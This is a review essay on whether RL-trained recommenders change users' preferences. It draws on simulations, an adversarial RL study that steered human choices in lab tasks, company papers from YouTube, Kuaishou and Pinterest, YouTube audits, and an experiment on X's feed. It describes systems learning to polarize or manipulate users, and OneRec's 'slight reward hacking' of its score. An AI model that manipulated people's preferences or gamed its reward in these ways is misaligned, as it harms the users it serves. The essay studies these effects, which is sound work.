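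Context swapping did not work here. All 20 copies of the site start with the same users, but each network changes its own audience, and soon the best article for one site is a poor choice for another. In the trials without population-based training, rotating the networks mainly impaired learning. In the trials with it, drift was about as fast and as large as it was without swapping. Context swapping requires interchangeable copies of the environment, which is possible with a prisoner's dilemma but not with groups of people, who differ before any recommender reaches them.

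### Showing partisans what they dislike

Kasirzadeh and Evans simulate a recommender that makes 30 political recommendations to a user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Each simulated user is defined by three click probabilities, one for each type of source. The strong left user clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. The moderate left user clicks on 30% of left-wing articles, 25% of centrist ones and 10% of right-wing ones. Two right-wing users mirror these, and a centrist clicks on 40% of centrist articles and 20% of the others.

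Users change only when the recommender shows them articles from the other side. Each right-wing article shown to a left-wing user multiplies that user's chance of clicking on later left-wing articles by a random factor that averages more than 1, with the chance capped at 75%. The same rule applies in reverse to right-wing users, and centrists never change.

The recommender is trained with Q-learning and receives one point per click. Its only information about the user is a record of how many articles it has shown from each source and how many the user clicked on. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose a simple form of Q-learning over the deep neural networks that large platforms would need, because the simple form provably approaches the best policy. A deep version might have settled on a good, harmless policy even if a manipulative one earned more clicks.

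The trained recommender handled left-wing users in three stages. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed left-wing and centrist articles, which revealed the user's leanings. In the second quarter, it showed mostly right-wing articles, although the user seldom clicked on them. For the second half, it returned to left-wing articles, which the user now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. The pattern also appeared with users who were not part of training, including one more extreme than any of the original five.

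A calculation shows why this detour increases total clicks. Suppose the factor is always 1.1 and the recommender has already identified a strong left user. Thirty left-wing articles would get 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks on average. Seven right-wing articles shown first would get only 0.7 clicks, but they would raise the user's click rate on left-wing articles to the 75% ceiling. The remaining 23 recommendations, all left-wing, would then get 17.25 clicks, for a total of about 18.

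The centrist user is a useful control. The same trained policy showed this user centrist articles from the start. Kasirzadeh and Evans define exploitation by comparing a recommender with one trained on users it cannot influence, and the centrist comes close to providing that comparison within a single simulation. This is better evidence for the fifth link, that the change occurs because it increases the recommender's reward, than anything available from a live platform, where no group of users is known to be immune to influence.

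How much the recommender gained is less clear. Kasirzadeh and Evans compare it with a crude policy that picks sources at random for the first ten recommendations and then sticks with whichever source did best. The crude policy earned a similar number of clicks. They find this worrying because training repeatedly converged on polarizing users when another policy would have done nearly as well. But about a third of the crude policy's random picks come from the opposing side, so it also accidentally polarizes partisans. With a factor of 1.1, those picks alone would raise the strong left user's click rate from 40% to about 55%. A fairer comparison would use a policy that avoids opposing articles once it has identified the user's side.

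The strategy also depends entirely on the rule that opposing articles harden people's views, often called a backfire effect. Kasirzadeh and Evans base the rule on work by the sociologist Christopher Bail, including a 2018 study titled "Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization". The simulation turns this finding about what can happen to political attitudes into a rule about clicks. The rule applies to every partisan on both wings and takes effect, on average, with every exposure, and no simulated user leaves out of annoyance.

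If opposing articles had no effect on real readers, the seven right-wing articles in the calculation would be wasted, and the session would get 9.9 clicks instead of 12. If they softened readers' views, it would get even fewer. A recommender trained on such readers would not learn to show them opposing articles first. Kasirzadeh and Evans describe their model of polarization as greatly simplified and intend it as a test of the learner, so the experiment is not evidence that platforms can radicalize people by showing them opposing views.

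Kasirzadeh and Evans also suggest a remedy but have not built it. A recommender could combine several models, each representing a group with an interest in the outcome, such as users, content creators or society at large. The model representing the user would account only for immediate engagement, and only the other models would use RL. This might not stop the recommender from changing what users want, because creators' earnings also depend on what users want, and an RL model representing creators could raise those earnings by changing it.

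### What the engagement figures leave out

In their 2022 paper on preference shifts, Carroll and colleagues represent each simulated user's taste and each item of content as directions on a circle. An item's value to a user is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. An exact match is worth 1, an item at right angles 0, and an item in the opposite direction −1. Engagement is the total value of the items a user chooses. Most users begin with tastes near 130°.

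Some tastes make users more predictable. A parameter β controls how reliably users choose what they like, and it peaks at two places on the circle, reaching 1 at 80° and 4 at 270°. A user at 80° is about 2.7 times as likely to choose an exact match as an equally common item at right angles to their taste. At 270° the ratio is about 55 to 1. Since predictable users choose fewer items they don't much like, a recommender can get more engagement from them. Carroll and colleagues call these two places attractor points.

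The users also expect future feeds to contain more of whatever is most common in the present one, and their tastes drift towards those that such feeds would satisfy. Carroll and colleagues adapted this rule from an economic theory in which people partly choose their own preferences and favour convenient ones. Under this rule, the recommender can change users' tastes by filling the feed with one kind of item until they come to like it.

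With random recommendations, users mostly drifted to the nearer attractor, at 80°. An RL recommender moved them to the more profitable one on the far side of the circle. A myopic recommender pushed them in the same direction, but less strongly.

To measure what engagement leaves out, Carroll and colleagues rescored the items users chose, first by the user's initial preferences and then by the preferences the same user would have developed with random recommendations. They also trained penalized recommenders, whose objective gave equal weight to engagement and these two scores. The figures below are averages over 1,000 simulated users.

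| Recommender | Engagement | Judged by initial preferences | Judged by preferences under random recommendations | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| RL | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| RL, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Measured by engagement alone, RL was a clear success, with a 31% increase over the myopic system. But by the users' original standards, the items they chose scored −0.08 in total, so they gained nothing.

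The penalty reversed this, but penalized RL produced 30% less engagement than ordinary RL and slightly less than the plain myopic recommender. It had the highest sum, as expected, because Carroll and colleagues trained it to maximize that sum. The items that users chose under penalized RL suited their initial preferences (6.21) better than their current ones (5.28), so the recommender was serving tastes that people had partly moved on from. This is a mild form of the lock-in that the formal models predict when an objective favours the original self. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that a recommender should not try to keep preferences from changing, which is one reason they include the second standard.

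The experiment assumes much of what Russell, one of its co-authors, claims about real users. In the simulation, some tastes make users more predictable, predictability raises engagement, and the recommender can move users towards those tastes. Carroll and colleagues admit that they chose a setting in which an RL system would act on its incentive to manipulate preferences, and that real settings may not have this property. The choice was reasonable, since testing a penalty requires some manipulation to penalize. But the jump from 5.71 to 7.49 is specific to this circle and its two attractors, so it isn't an estimate of how much a platform could gain by changing its users.

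### Drift without planning

The myopic recommender in the table did not plan ahead. It showed users what would engage them at that moment, but their tastes still adapted to it, moving towards 270°, and they ended up choosing items worth only 1.99 by their initial standards. Users' interests also drifted on the simulated news site, even without population-based training.

Carroll and colleagues cite three older studies of undesirable influence by myopic systems: *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang and colleagues, 2019), *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2018) and *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Mansoury and colleagues, 2020). In all three, the researchers wrote the rules for user behaviour by hand.

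A feedback loop of this kind can leave people worse off, as the title of Chaney and colleagues' paper indicates, even if the recommender has found no strategy for changing them. Drift alone therefore doesn't support the second link. The relevant evidence is the extra drift that appears when the simulated users stay the same but training starts to reward later effects, which in Carroll and colleagues' table is the fall from 1.99 to −0.08. Kasirzadeh and Evans did not compare their recommender with a myopic one, but its strategy would make little sense for a myopic recommender, because it spends a quarter of the session showing people articles they rarely click on.

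### Learning from a model of the user

A recommender company can't observe its users' preferences directly, and experimenting with RL on live users could harm them. Carroll and colleagues therefore tested whether records of past behaviour would be enough to train a recommender. They trained a neural network on 7,500 records of simulated users choosing from feeds, without giving it the users' preferences. The network learned to infer preferences from choices and to predict how a new recommender would change them. The researchers then trained recommenders entirely against this network and tested them on the original simulated users.

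The penalty still worked when RL was trained only on the network. Penalized RL scored 5.61 by users' initial preferences, compared with 6.21 when Carroll and colleagues trained it directly on the users. But the manipulation also carried over. Ordinary RL trained only on the network got 6.40 in engagement from the simulated users themselves, but scored −1.24 by their initial preferences, which is worse than when it was trained directly on them.

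The network was too optimistic as a detector. It estimated that the RL recommender trained directly on users would score 1.28 by their initial preferences, but the true score was −0.08. It still ranked the penalized recommender above the unpenalized one, which is what a company choosing between them would need. However, the conditions were favourable. Carroll and colleagues gave the network the correct formula for turning preferences into choices (though it still worked with a moderately wrong one), and many of the records came from a recommender that offered an even mix of content most of the time. A real platform's records come largely from systems that were already choosing what people would see.

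### An optimizer tested on people

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, used the same two-stage method with real people. They first trained a neural network to imitate how volunteers behaved in a laboratory task, then used RL to train a second program, called the adversary, to control what the imitation did. Finally, they tested the adversary on new volunteers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs.

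In the first experiment, people repeatedly chose between two squares, and a smiling or sad face showed whether they had earned a reward. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would earn one. It aimed to make people choose one particular square, the target. It could not simply assign more rewards to the target, because it had to assign exactly 25 to each square.

Dezfouli and colleagues built the imitation from the choices of 484 people and tested the adversary on 157 others. These people chose the target 70% of the time, significantly more than the roughly 50% expected if they had responded only to the number of rewards, which was equal for both options (P < 0.001). The adversary had achieved 76.4% against the imitation, so most, but not all, of its effect carried over to real people.

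In simulated runs, the adversary did this by first rewarding the target repeatedly. Once a person had settled on that square, it used up the other square's rewards when the person was unlikely to choose it and so would not see them. It then rewarded the target only occasionally, which was enough to keep the person there. When someone strayed from the target, the adversary briefly increased its rewards. Some people tended to return to the target after an unrewarded try at the other square, so the adversary placed a reward on the other square immediately after they left it.

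These tactics depend on an accurate model of the person. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary against a Q-learning program, and it got that program to choose the target 73.4% of the time. The same adversary got the imitation of human choices to pick the target 58.1% of the time. The adversary trained on human behaviour succeeded 55.2% of the time against Q-learning. Strategies learned on simulated users may therefore transfer poorly to people if the simulation is wrong. This is a reason to doubt that a real platform's recommender would follow the three stages in Kasirzadeh and Evans's experiment. But a platform with years of behavioural records has much better data for building an accurate model than those researchers had.

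The second experiment tested self-control. People saw a sequence of 350 shapes and had to press the space bar for the common kind, which made up 90% of them, but not for the rare kind. The adversary put more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people made more mistakes. The 139 people who saw its sequence made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 for a random order (P < 0.001). The increase is small, but the adversary could change only the order of the shapes and received no information about how each person was doing.

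The third experiment is the most relevant to recommenders because the adversary's objective did not include steering anyone. In it, an investor receives 20 units in each of ten rounds and can send any part of them to a trustee. The experimenter triples what the investor sends, and the trustee decides how much to return. People played the investor, and the adversary played the trustee. Dezfouli and colleagues trained one version to earn as much as possible over the ten rounds.

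Since people invest more after a generous repayment, this adversary learned to make high repayments early. If someone invested very little in the first few rounds, it returned up to 75% of the tripled sum. Later it cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. With 209 people, it earned significantly more than a trustee that repaid at random (P < 0.001). Dezfouli and colleagues show the size of the gain only in a chart.

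The system was scored only on its own earnings, and nobody had told it to build trust. It still gave up some earnings to change how people would treat it later, and real people responded as the strategy required.

The same method could also produce a better result for both sides. Another version of the adversary was trained to equalize the players' total earnings. For example, if someone sends 10 units, the trustee receives 30, and returning 10 leaves each player with 20. In games with 155 people, this version left a smaller gap between the players than the other trustees did. It also started with generous repayments, which led people to invest more, and later repaid in proportion to what they sent. Both versions raised their scores by influencing people, and whether those people benefited depended on what the score measured.

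None of the three experiments establishes the third link, which requires people's preferences to change. Someone who favours one square still wants smiling faces but is mistaken about where to find them. An investor who sends more money has come to expect more back. Tired people who press the wrong key do so by mistake, not because they now prefer it. The tasks were also short and artificial, so they don't show whether an optimizer can change what people want over weeks, while the rest of their lives also influences them.

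Researchers have more recently begun to study how such steering might be detected. *Attractor Inversion* replaces the networks that imitate human choices with much smaller ones that researchers can inspect, and applies them to the two-square and space-bar tasks. According to its analysis, an adversary changes the state that people's decisions settle into when no rewards arrive, so that this resting point switches sides, rather than pushing people one choice at a time. The paper proposes auditing reward schedules for this signature. If the method works outside the laboratory, an auditor could look for steering without knowing what a system's designers intended. *Adversarial Testing in LLMs* (2025) uses the two-square and trust games with language models instead of volunteers, so it tests a different danger, that someone could manipulate an AI.

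The trust game is better evidence for the second link than any of the recommender simulations, because its reactions came from people and were not written by the researchers. Together, the game and the simulations make it hard to argue that ordinary learning methods can't find strategies that work by changing people. They don't settle Freitas-Groff's doubt about deployed recommenders, because in these experiments the options were few, the payoff usually came within a few dozen steps, and little else competed for the subject's attention. He also expected a commercial recommender to gain more from serving existing tastes than from changing them. The 60% threshold on the simulated news site suggests that this balance can shift as predictions improve, so not finding the strategy in today's recommenders would be weak evidence about more capable ones.

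## Deployed systems: design documents, audits and usage logs

In the formal models, a system's incentive to change users depends partly on how far into the future its results are scored. Companies' own papers describe what engineers reward and over what period, but contain much less about what users want. Outside researchers have tried to infer that from audits and viewing records.

### What the companies reward

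*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a reinforcement learning recommender that Google ran on YouTube. It is one of many programs that select candidate videos, which a separate model ranks before users see them. The reward reflects activity such as clicks and watch time, and a video that the user doesn't click on gets a reward of zero. Training credits each video with the reward from the next 4 to 10 hours. The system represents the user as a list of numbers, which it updates from past interactions to follow the user's changing interests.

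That horizon covers an evening's viewing but not a slow change of taste. Two shortcuts limit the system further. It trains only on videos that earned some reward, and its user model leaves out the rest, on the assumption that people hardly notice them. The polarizing strategy in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation depended on articles that users mostly ignored, so this recommender would have had little chance of learning it. The system also learns from the logs of earlier recommenders, and corrects for how its choices differ from theirs only at the current recommendation. A video therefore gets credit for what users did next under the older systems, but little for starting a sequence that only the new system would complete.

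The largest gain in viewing time that Chen and colleagues report from a new method is 0.85%. The new method accounted for the fact that YouTube recommends several videos at once. The gain doesn't measure the benefit of planning ahead, because both versions in the test had the same reward function. Each successful change became the baseline for the next test, so the gains can't be added together, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes.

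The Facebook system from the forum discussion decides whether to send or drop each notification. Gauci, Conti and colleagues (2018) report in *Horizon* that it replaced models that predicted clicks and "meaningful interactions". The reinforcement learning version is rewarded for interactions and activity on Facebook and penalised for each notification it sends. Its inputs are features of the person and of the notification. A controller keeps its behaviour in line with the old system's, which discourages it from simply sending more notifications. A related system, for people who run Facebook pages, learned from several weeks of data. Gauci and colleagues report improvements from both systems but give no figures.

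Facebook's engineers had also built a tool to help judge whether a myopic method would do as well. Before training, it checks for a recorded feature that depends on the system's actions and predicts reward. If there is none, a simpler method that doesn't plan ahead will do. This check is a practical counterpart to looking for a path through the user in a causal diagram, but the feature it finds need not be a preference. It could be how recently someone opened the app, which a notification can change by reminding them of something they already wanted to see.

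A system at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, is optimized over a much longer period. Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, trained it to minimize the total time between a user's visits. Each gap between visits counts 5% less than the one before, so a gap 20 visits later still has about 36% of the weight. The system is also rewarded for watch time and interactions. Its inputs are the user's age, gender and location, some statistics on past behaviour, and the user's responses to the last few batches of videos.

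This system influences which videos people see by setting eight weights, which determine how much the ranking depends on predictions of likes, comments, watch time and so on. It has no setting for showing someone more of a particular political view, though a change of weights might have that effect. In a simulator built from Kuaishou's logs, a basic version that counted only the next return brought users back after 2.00 days on average. Counting later returns as well reduced this to 1.96 days. On the live app, the full system increased app opens by 0.45% and daily users by 0.2%, compared with an automatic search for good weights.

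A later Kuaishou system openly aims to change how users behave towards particular creators. In *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) track each pair of user and creator and reward clicks, longer views, follows and gifts over the whole relationship, to strengthen what they call "mutual stickiness". Only about 0.01% of their training examples include a gift, so the system also learns from the more common steps that usually precede one. The design appears to go beyond predicting the next click, but a user who starts sending gifts may have formed an attachment because of the system, or may have discovered a creator they would have loved anyway.

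### Reinforcement learning without a long horizon

Several companies have since adopted generative recommenders, which produce an item's identifier piece by piece, much as a language model produces a sentence. Many of these systems are trained with RL, but they don't necessarily plan ahead. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), from Kuaishou, describes a network that predicts how a user will engage with a video. Kuaishou then uses RL to train the recommender to pick videos with high predicted engagement. The reward concerns one video at a time, so the system is close to myopic. Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) likewise argue, in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction*, that OneRec and similar systems learn to match the company's ranking model rather than to optimize long-term reward.

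OneRec also shows how a recommender can raise its score without serving users better or changing them. One adjustment to its training increased predicted viewing by 5.61% but time in the app by only 0.04%. The engineers attribute the difference to "slight reward hacking", meaning that the recommender exploited flaws in the score. A system that can exploit such flaws gains less from changing people, which is harder. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a successor that adds rewards based on users' actual responses, which leaves less room to exploit errors in predicted responses. It increased time in the app by 0.467% on Kuaishou and 0.741% on Kuaishou Lite.

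Without filters, OneRec showed users far more viral videos, many of them clips that content farms had copied from elsewhere. This fits reallyeli's simpler account that a system shows people more of whatever they already respond to. When the engineers reduced the reward for such videos, exposure to them fell by 9.59% while watch time and time in the app stayed stable.

Some newer systems do optimize over longer periods. At Pinterest, Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *RecoMind*, trained a recommender to increase engagement over a whole session. On a video platform, it raised the number of videos people watched for more than ten seconds by 15.81%, compared with conventional training. That gain is much larger than those at YouTube or Kuaishou, though the measures differ, and a single session leaves little time for anyone's tastes to change. Matveev and colleagues, at the Russian company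 VK, also optimize whole sessions of music listening. Their system simulates a listener's responses to possible recommendations before choosing one, much as Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary trained against a simulated person. They have tested it only on recorded data.

*Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), another Pinterest paper, describes a one-step method with a longer-term goal. The method ranks items by the probability that a user will save them and later come back to them. In a test with 24 million users, this raised the number of active users by 0.1%.

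| System | What raises the score | How far ahead it counts | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube (Chen and colleagues) | Clicks, watch time and similar activity | 4–10 hours | Viewing time +0.85%, not due to the horizon |
| Facebook notifications (Gauci and colleagues) | Interactions and activity, less a penalty for sending | Several weeks of data in the version for page administrators | No figures |
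| Kuaishou retention (Cai and colleagues) | Early return, watch time, interactions | Many visits | App opens +0.45%, daily users +0.2% |
| Kuaishou OneRec (*OneRec Technical Report*) | Predicted engagement | One video | Time in app +0.26% and, on the Lite version, +0.22% from adding RL |
| Pinterest session model (Ben Ayed and colleagues) | Engagement during a visit | One session | Videos watched for over 10 seconds +15.81% |
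| Pinterest revisits (*Save, Revisit, Retain*) | Predicted saves and revisits | Until the user comes back to the item | Active users +0.1% |

Some deployed recommenders therefore optimize over a long enough period that slowly changing users could increase the systems' reward. The clearest examples are the two at Kuaishou that reward repeated visits and lasting relationships with creators. YouTube's recommender optimizes only hours ahead, and OneRec's training barely accounts for future outcomes.

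### When the company has a longer horizon than the model

In Krueger and colleagues' simulations, selection among myopic learners could favour those that influenced their users. Companies select among versions of a recommender with A/B tests, which give different versions to randomly chosen groups of users. Kuaishou judged OneRec after a week, on time in the app and a seven-day measure of retention. Pinterest tested the system in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) for three to four weeks. One measure was the number of sessions in which users took an action such as saving or searching. That number correlates with how many people use Pinterest each week.

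Suppose two recommenders predict the next click equally well, but one happens to make its users slightly more eager to return. Their time in the app grows by 0.05% a week relative to the other group's. After one week, the gap is smaller than the 0.1% change that engineers at Kuaishou regard as significant. After four weeks it is 0.2%, and the company launches that version. Training didn't reward either model for influencing users, but the company has selected one of them for its influence. If it does this repeatedly, the effects could accumulate.

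The argument depends on how companies assign users to groups. *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) describes a test on Kuaishou's Brazilian app that assigned each device to a single version, so a version that made someone more likely to return kept the benefit. If users switched versions at every visit, competing versions would share the benefit, as they do under Krueger and colleagues' context swapping, but the company couldn't then tell which version had improved retention. Keeping each user on one version lets a company measure long-term effects, and it also lets the company select for influence on users.

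Some of this selection is automatic. Cai and colleagues used the cross-entropy method as their baseline, which they describe as widely used for choosing ranking weights. It tries many settings, keeps the best and generates new ones near them. If the settings are scored on retention, the search can favour weights that change users, even though the models that supply the predictions predict only the next response.

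None of these company papers tests for this effect on real users, and there are reasons to expect it to be weaker than in the simulations. Population-based training copies a successful network, including whatever it has learned about influencing its environment. A company that copies a successful design and retrains it keeps that influence only if it comes from the design, for example from the weight given to comments. A company that runs four-week tests can also make at most 13 successive selections a year, although it can test many changes side by side. Longer tests can benefit users, because a version that misleads or annoys people may drive them away before the test ends.

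### Better matching or changed users

An A/B test can show that a new recommender caused people to spend more time in an app. Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, so a general trend in tastes can't explain the difference. But the result doesn't show whether people's wants changed or whether they spent more time because of better matching, discovery or habit. Chen and colleagues took a 0.53% rise in videos viewed as a sign that users were enjoying themselves more, which is one possible reading.

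The timing of a gain provides only limited evidence about whether users changed. At Kuaishou, the retention system's advantage grew slowly for 80 days and then sharply until about day 100. Facebook's notification system at first matched its predecessor and later outperformed it. Gradual changes in users could produce this pattern, but so could improvements in the systems, which were both still learning during the tests. Facebook's engineers attribute their system's later gain to daily retraining on data it had generated. The sharp rise at Kuaishou after day 80 also looks more like the result of a change in the system or its circumstances than of a slow change in taste.

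A company could learn more by giving both groups the same recommender after the test. Henning Hohnhold and others at Google did something similar with advertisements in 2015 and found that people's earlier experience of ads affected how readily they clicked on later ones. This was a lasting change in users, though probably in what they expected from ads rather than in what they wanted. The company would also have to stop the recommender from using data collected about each person during the test. Otherwise the two groups would still get different feeds, as happened after the moderation campaign in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*.

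Most of these tests compare one engagement-driven recommender with another. If both change their users in the same way, the effect cancels out, so a difference of 0.2% between two versions sets no upper limit on how much either of them changes people. The small published gains are therefore not good evidence for Freitas-Groff's expectation that any benefit from changing users would be minor.

### What YouTube shows partisans

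Outside researchers can examine what a platform recommends and what people watch, but they can't see its training objective. Most of their work concerns political radicalization on YouTube, the kind of change Russell had in mind.

In 2020, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and others tracked people who commented on political YouTube channels and found that many who commented on "alt-right" videos had earlier commented on milder channels. They also followed YouTube's recommendations without a personal viewing history, and could reach alt-right channels through recommended channels but not through recommended videos. The comments are evidence that some people moved towards more extreme content, but not that the recommender caused the change. These people may have been changing for other reasons, or may have found channels that suited views they already held.

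A 2023 study by Annie Chen and others combined a survey of Americans with records of what they viewed. Most viewing of extremist YouTube channels came from a small group who had already expressed high levels of racial and gender resentment. They often subscribed to the channels or followed links from other sites, and people who didn't subscribe rarely received recommendations for them. This makes it unlikely that YouTube was converting large numbers of ordinary viewers at the time. The study is weaker evidence about how the group became resentful, since earlier viewing could have contributed.

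Both kinds of evidence lack a comparison with what the same person would have watched without recommendations. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) make this point in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. An audit might find that someone who clicks only on recommendations ends up watching partisan videos, but the recommender has added nothing if the same person would have watched equally partisan videos while ignoring the recommendations. Studies that follow viewers over months record what people clicked on but not what YouTube offered them. They find that, on average, people's viewing of radical content does not grow over time and closely tracks what they view elsewhere.

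Hosseinmardi and colleagues used bots (automated accounts) to try to supply the missing comparison. They started with the desktop browsing records of 87,988 Americans from October 2021 to December 2022, and took sequences of 120 videos from people who had watched at least 140. Viewers who watched mostly far-right content accounted for 1.12% of the sequences, so the researchers oversampled them. The main experiment used 125 sequences, 32 from centrists and 93 from the far-right group.

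For each sequence, four bots watched the same first 60 videos, which gave YouTube the same evidence about their tastes. One bot then watched the person's next 60 videos. The other three followed fixed rules. One took the first recommendation beside the video, one took a random recommendation from beside the video, and one took a random recommendation from the home page. Any difference between the person's videos and a rule-following bot's reflected the person's choices rather than the recommender.

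The rule-following bots watched less partisan videos on average. The difference was small for bots that had copied a centrist's history and grew with the partisanship of the person copied. Home-page recommendations were the most moderate. The bots' viewing didn't become more extreme over time. The researchers' statistical model explained only 3% to 7% of the variation in the difference, so individual viewing sequences could be far from the average.

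A second experiment tested how long YouTube's recommendations reflect a taste after someone abandons it. Bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations essentially disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 views, whether the history contained 30 videos or 120. They lasted longer on the home page, especially for bots with a longer history.

These results count against Russell's account as applied to political videos on YouTube in this period. If the recommender gained from making people more extreme, it should have led partisans to more extreme videos, or at least kept offering far-right videos to people who were moving away from them, but it did neither. YouTube had changed its algorithm substantially in 2019, though, so the experiments can't show what happened before then.

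They also can't show whether YouTube changes what people want, because bots don't want anything. Hosseinmardi and colleagues treat the difference between the person's viewing and the bot's as the person's preference. But that person may have used YouTube for years, so this preference would include any earlier effect of the recommender on their tastes. Moderate recommendations also don't necessarily make people more moderate. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, articles from the other side hardened partisans' views, and a bot that recorded only what appeared on the screen would have missed this.

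### Narrower tastes and more predictable users

Russell's mechanism could also work outside politics, if a recommender made people easier to serve by narrowing their taste in films or music. In 2014, Tien Nguyen and others looked for this narrowing in the records of MovieLens, a film-rating site. The films that the site recommended to people became slightly less varied over time. But the narrowing was weaker among users who watched what the site recommended, and they also gave films higher ratings. One would expect stronger narrowing among these users if following recommendations caused it, though people who take recommendations may differ from those who don't.

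Spotify's records look more favourable to Russell. Ashton Anderson and others reported in 2020 that people listened to less varied music when they relied on recommendations. People whose listening became more varied over time had usually shifted towards finding music for themselves. The researchers also ran a randomized experiment, in which recommendations worked better for listeners with narrower tastes. This suggests that narrower tastes can be easier to satisfy, which bears on the fourth link. But listeners with varied tastes were more likely to stay with Spotify and to become paying subscribers. Narrowing people's tastes might therefore improve a system's score if it is judged on responses to recommendations, but lower it if it is judged on retention.

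A recommender's training method can narrow a feed even when the user's tastes haven't narrowed. Chen and colleagues found that YouTube's recommender favoured some videos partly because its predecessors had recommended them often. When they corrected for this, the share of nominations from outside the most popular choices nearly tripled, with no significant change in viewing time. Before the correction, someone who saw only the viewing records could have mistaken the training flaw for a change in what people liked.

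Predictability is even harder to measure from logs. A platform's predictions improve as it collects more data and builds better models, so greater accuracy doesn't mean that users have become more predictable. Researchers could partly correct for this by training the same model on equal amounts of data from a person's first and later months. They would also need to test the model on randomly chosen items, because someone whose feed contains only cooking videos will reliably watch cooking videos. Researchers can't tell whether that person has lost interest in other subjects without seeing how they respond to them.

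## Randomized experiments on people and live platforms

Viewing records can't show what a person would have come to want without a recommender, but a randomized experiment comes closer. If chance decides who gets which recommendations, a later difference between large groups is probably due to the recommendations. What researchers can learn still depends on what they change and measure. On live platforms, they have mostly measured political opinions and clicks, and they have tended to take a recommender away from people who already used it rather than introduce one to people who didn't.

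### Displayed ratings and slanted menus

Some recommenders show people a prediction of how much they will like something. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013), in *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, ran three laboratory experiments to test whether these predictions affect the ratings people give afterwards. Viewers rated television programmes immediately after watching them, and their ratings moved towards the prediction they had been shown. The effect increased linearly with how far the researchers had shifted the prediction. It also depended on how reliable people thought the system was, which suggests that they weren't simply repeating the last number they had seen.

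Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues found in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* that graphical displays of recommendations distorted users' ratings less than numerical ones, but no display eliminated the distortion. *Understanding the Effects of Recommender Systems on Consumer Views and Behaviors*, a talk at the Erasmus Research Institute of Management, reports that displayed recommendations also affect how much people will pay.

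A system scored on ratings could exploit this by displaying inflated predictions and collecting higher ratings for the same programmes. That would resemble beneficiary tampering, but a rating is only a report of how much someone liked something. A viewer who can't decide between three stars and four may go with a trusted prediction without having enjoyed the programme any more. Willingness to pay is better evidence for the third link, that real users' preferences change, although a buyer may treat the recommendation as information about quality. The experiments can't test the fifth link, that the change occurs because it raises the system's score, since the researchers chose the numbers and no system learned to inflate them.

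Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, tested political opinions instead. They built a YouTube-like website with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. Participants answered questions about their views. A week later, they watched a first video and then chose each next one from four recommendations, up to five videos in total. For some participants, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched, while for others the four were evenly split. The researchers drew both sets from YouTube's actual recommendations but made the slanted set more partisan than YouTube's own, partly because audits conducted after 2019 can't show what the earlier algorithm might have done.

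These three experiments tested the "filter bubble", in which a recommender offers more of what someone has already watched. A fourth tested the "rabbit hole", in which the material also becomes more extreme. It showed people a fixed sequence of videos that either stayed at the same level or became more extreme.

Across the four experiments, with 8,883 participants, the slanted recommendations changed which videos people watched and how long they stayed, but barely changed their opinions. Political moderates did respond to which side their first video took, so the surveys could detect some persuasion. Liu and colleagues don't rule out effects from longer exposure or on small groups of susceptible people. The short exposure is a serious limit, since participants watched for an average of 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. The experiments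 are evidence against quick mass conversion, but they provide little evidence about slow shifts that a long-horizon recommender would need weeks or months to produce.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

A much longer experiment on a real platform did find a change in opinions. In 2023, users of X, formerly Twitter, could choose between an algorithmic feed called "For you" and a chronological one containing only posts from accounts they followed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues compared the two feeds without the company's involvement and reported the results in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). They recruited active American users through a polling firm, randomly assigned each to one of the feeds, and paid them to keep to it for about seven weeks. The main sample was the 4,965 people who completed both surveys.

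Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. Random assignment therefore produced two experiments, one testing the effect of switching the algorithm on for chronological users and the other the effect of switching it off for algorithmic users. In each, the comparison group kept its original feed.

Switching the algorithm on raised a combined measure of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved an index of opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. The shift in opinion would take someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on either measure. Neither switch affected partisanship, hostility towards the opposing party or wellbeing.

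The raw percentages show the asymmetry:

| | Chronological throughout | Switched to algorithm | Algorithm throughout | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Considers investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Has a negative view of Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
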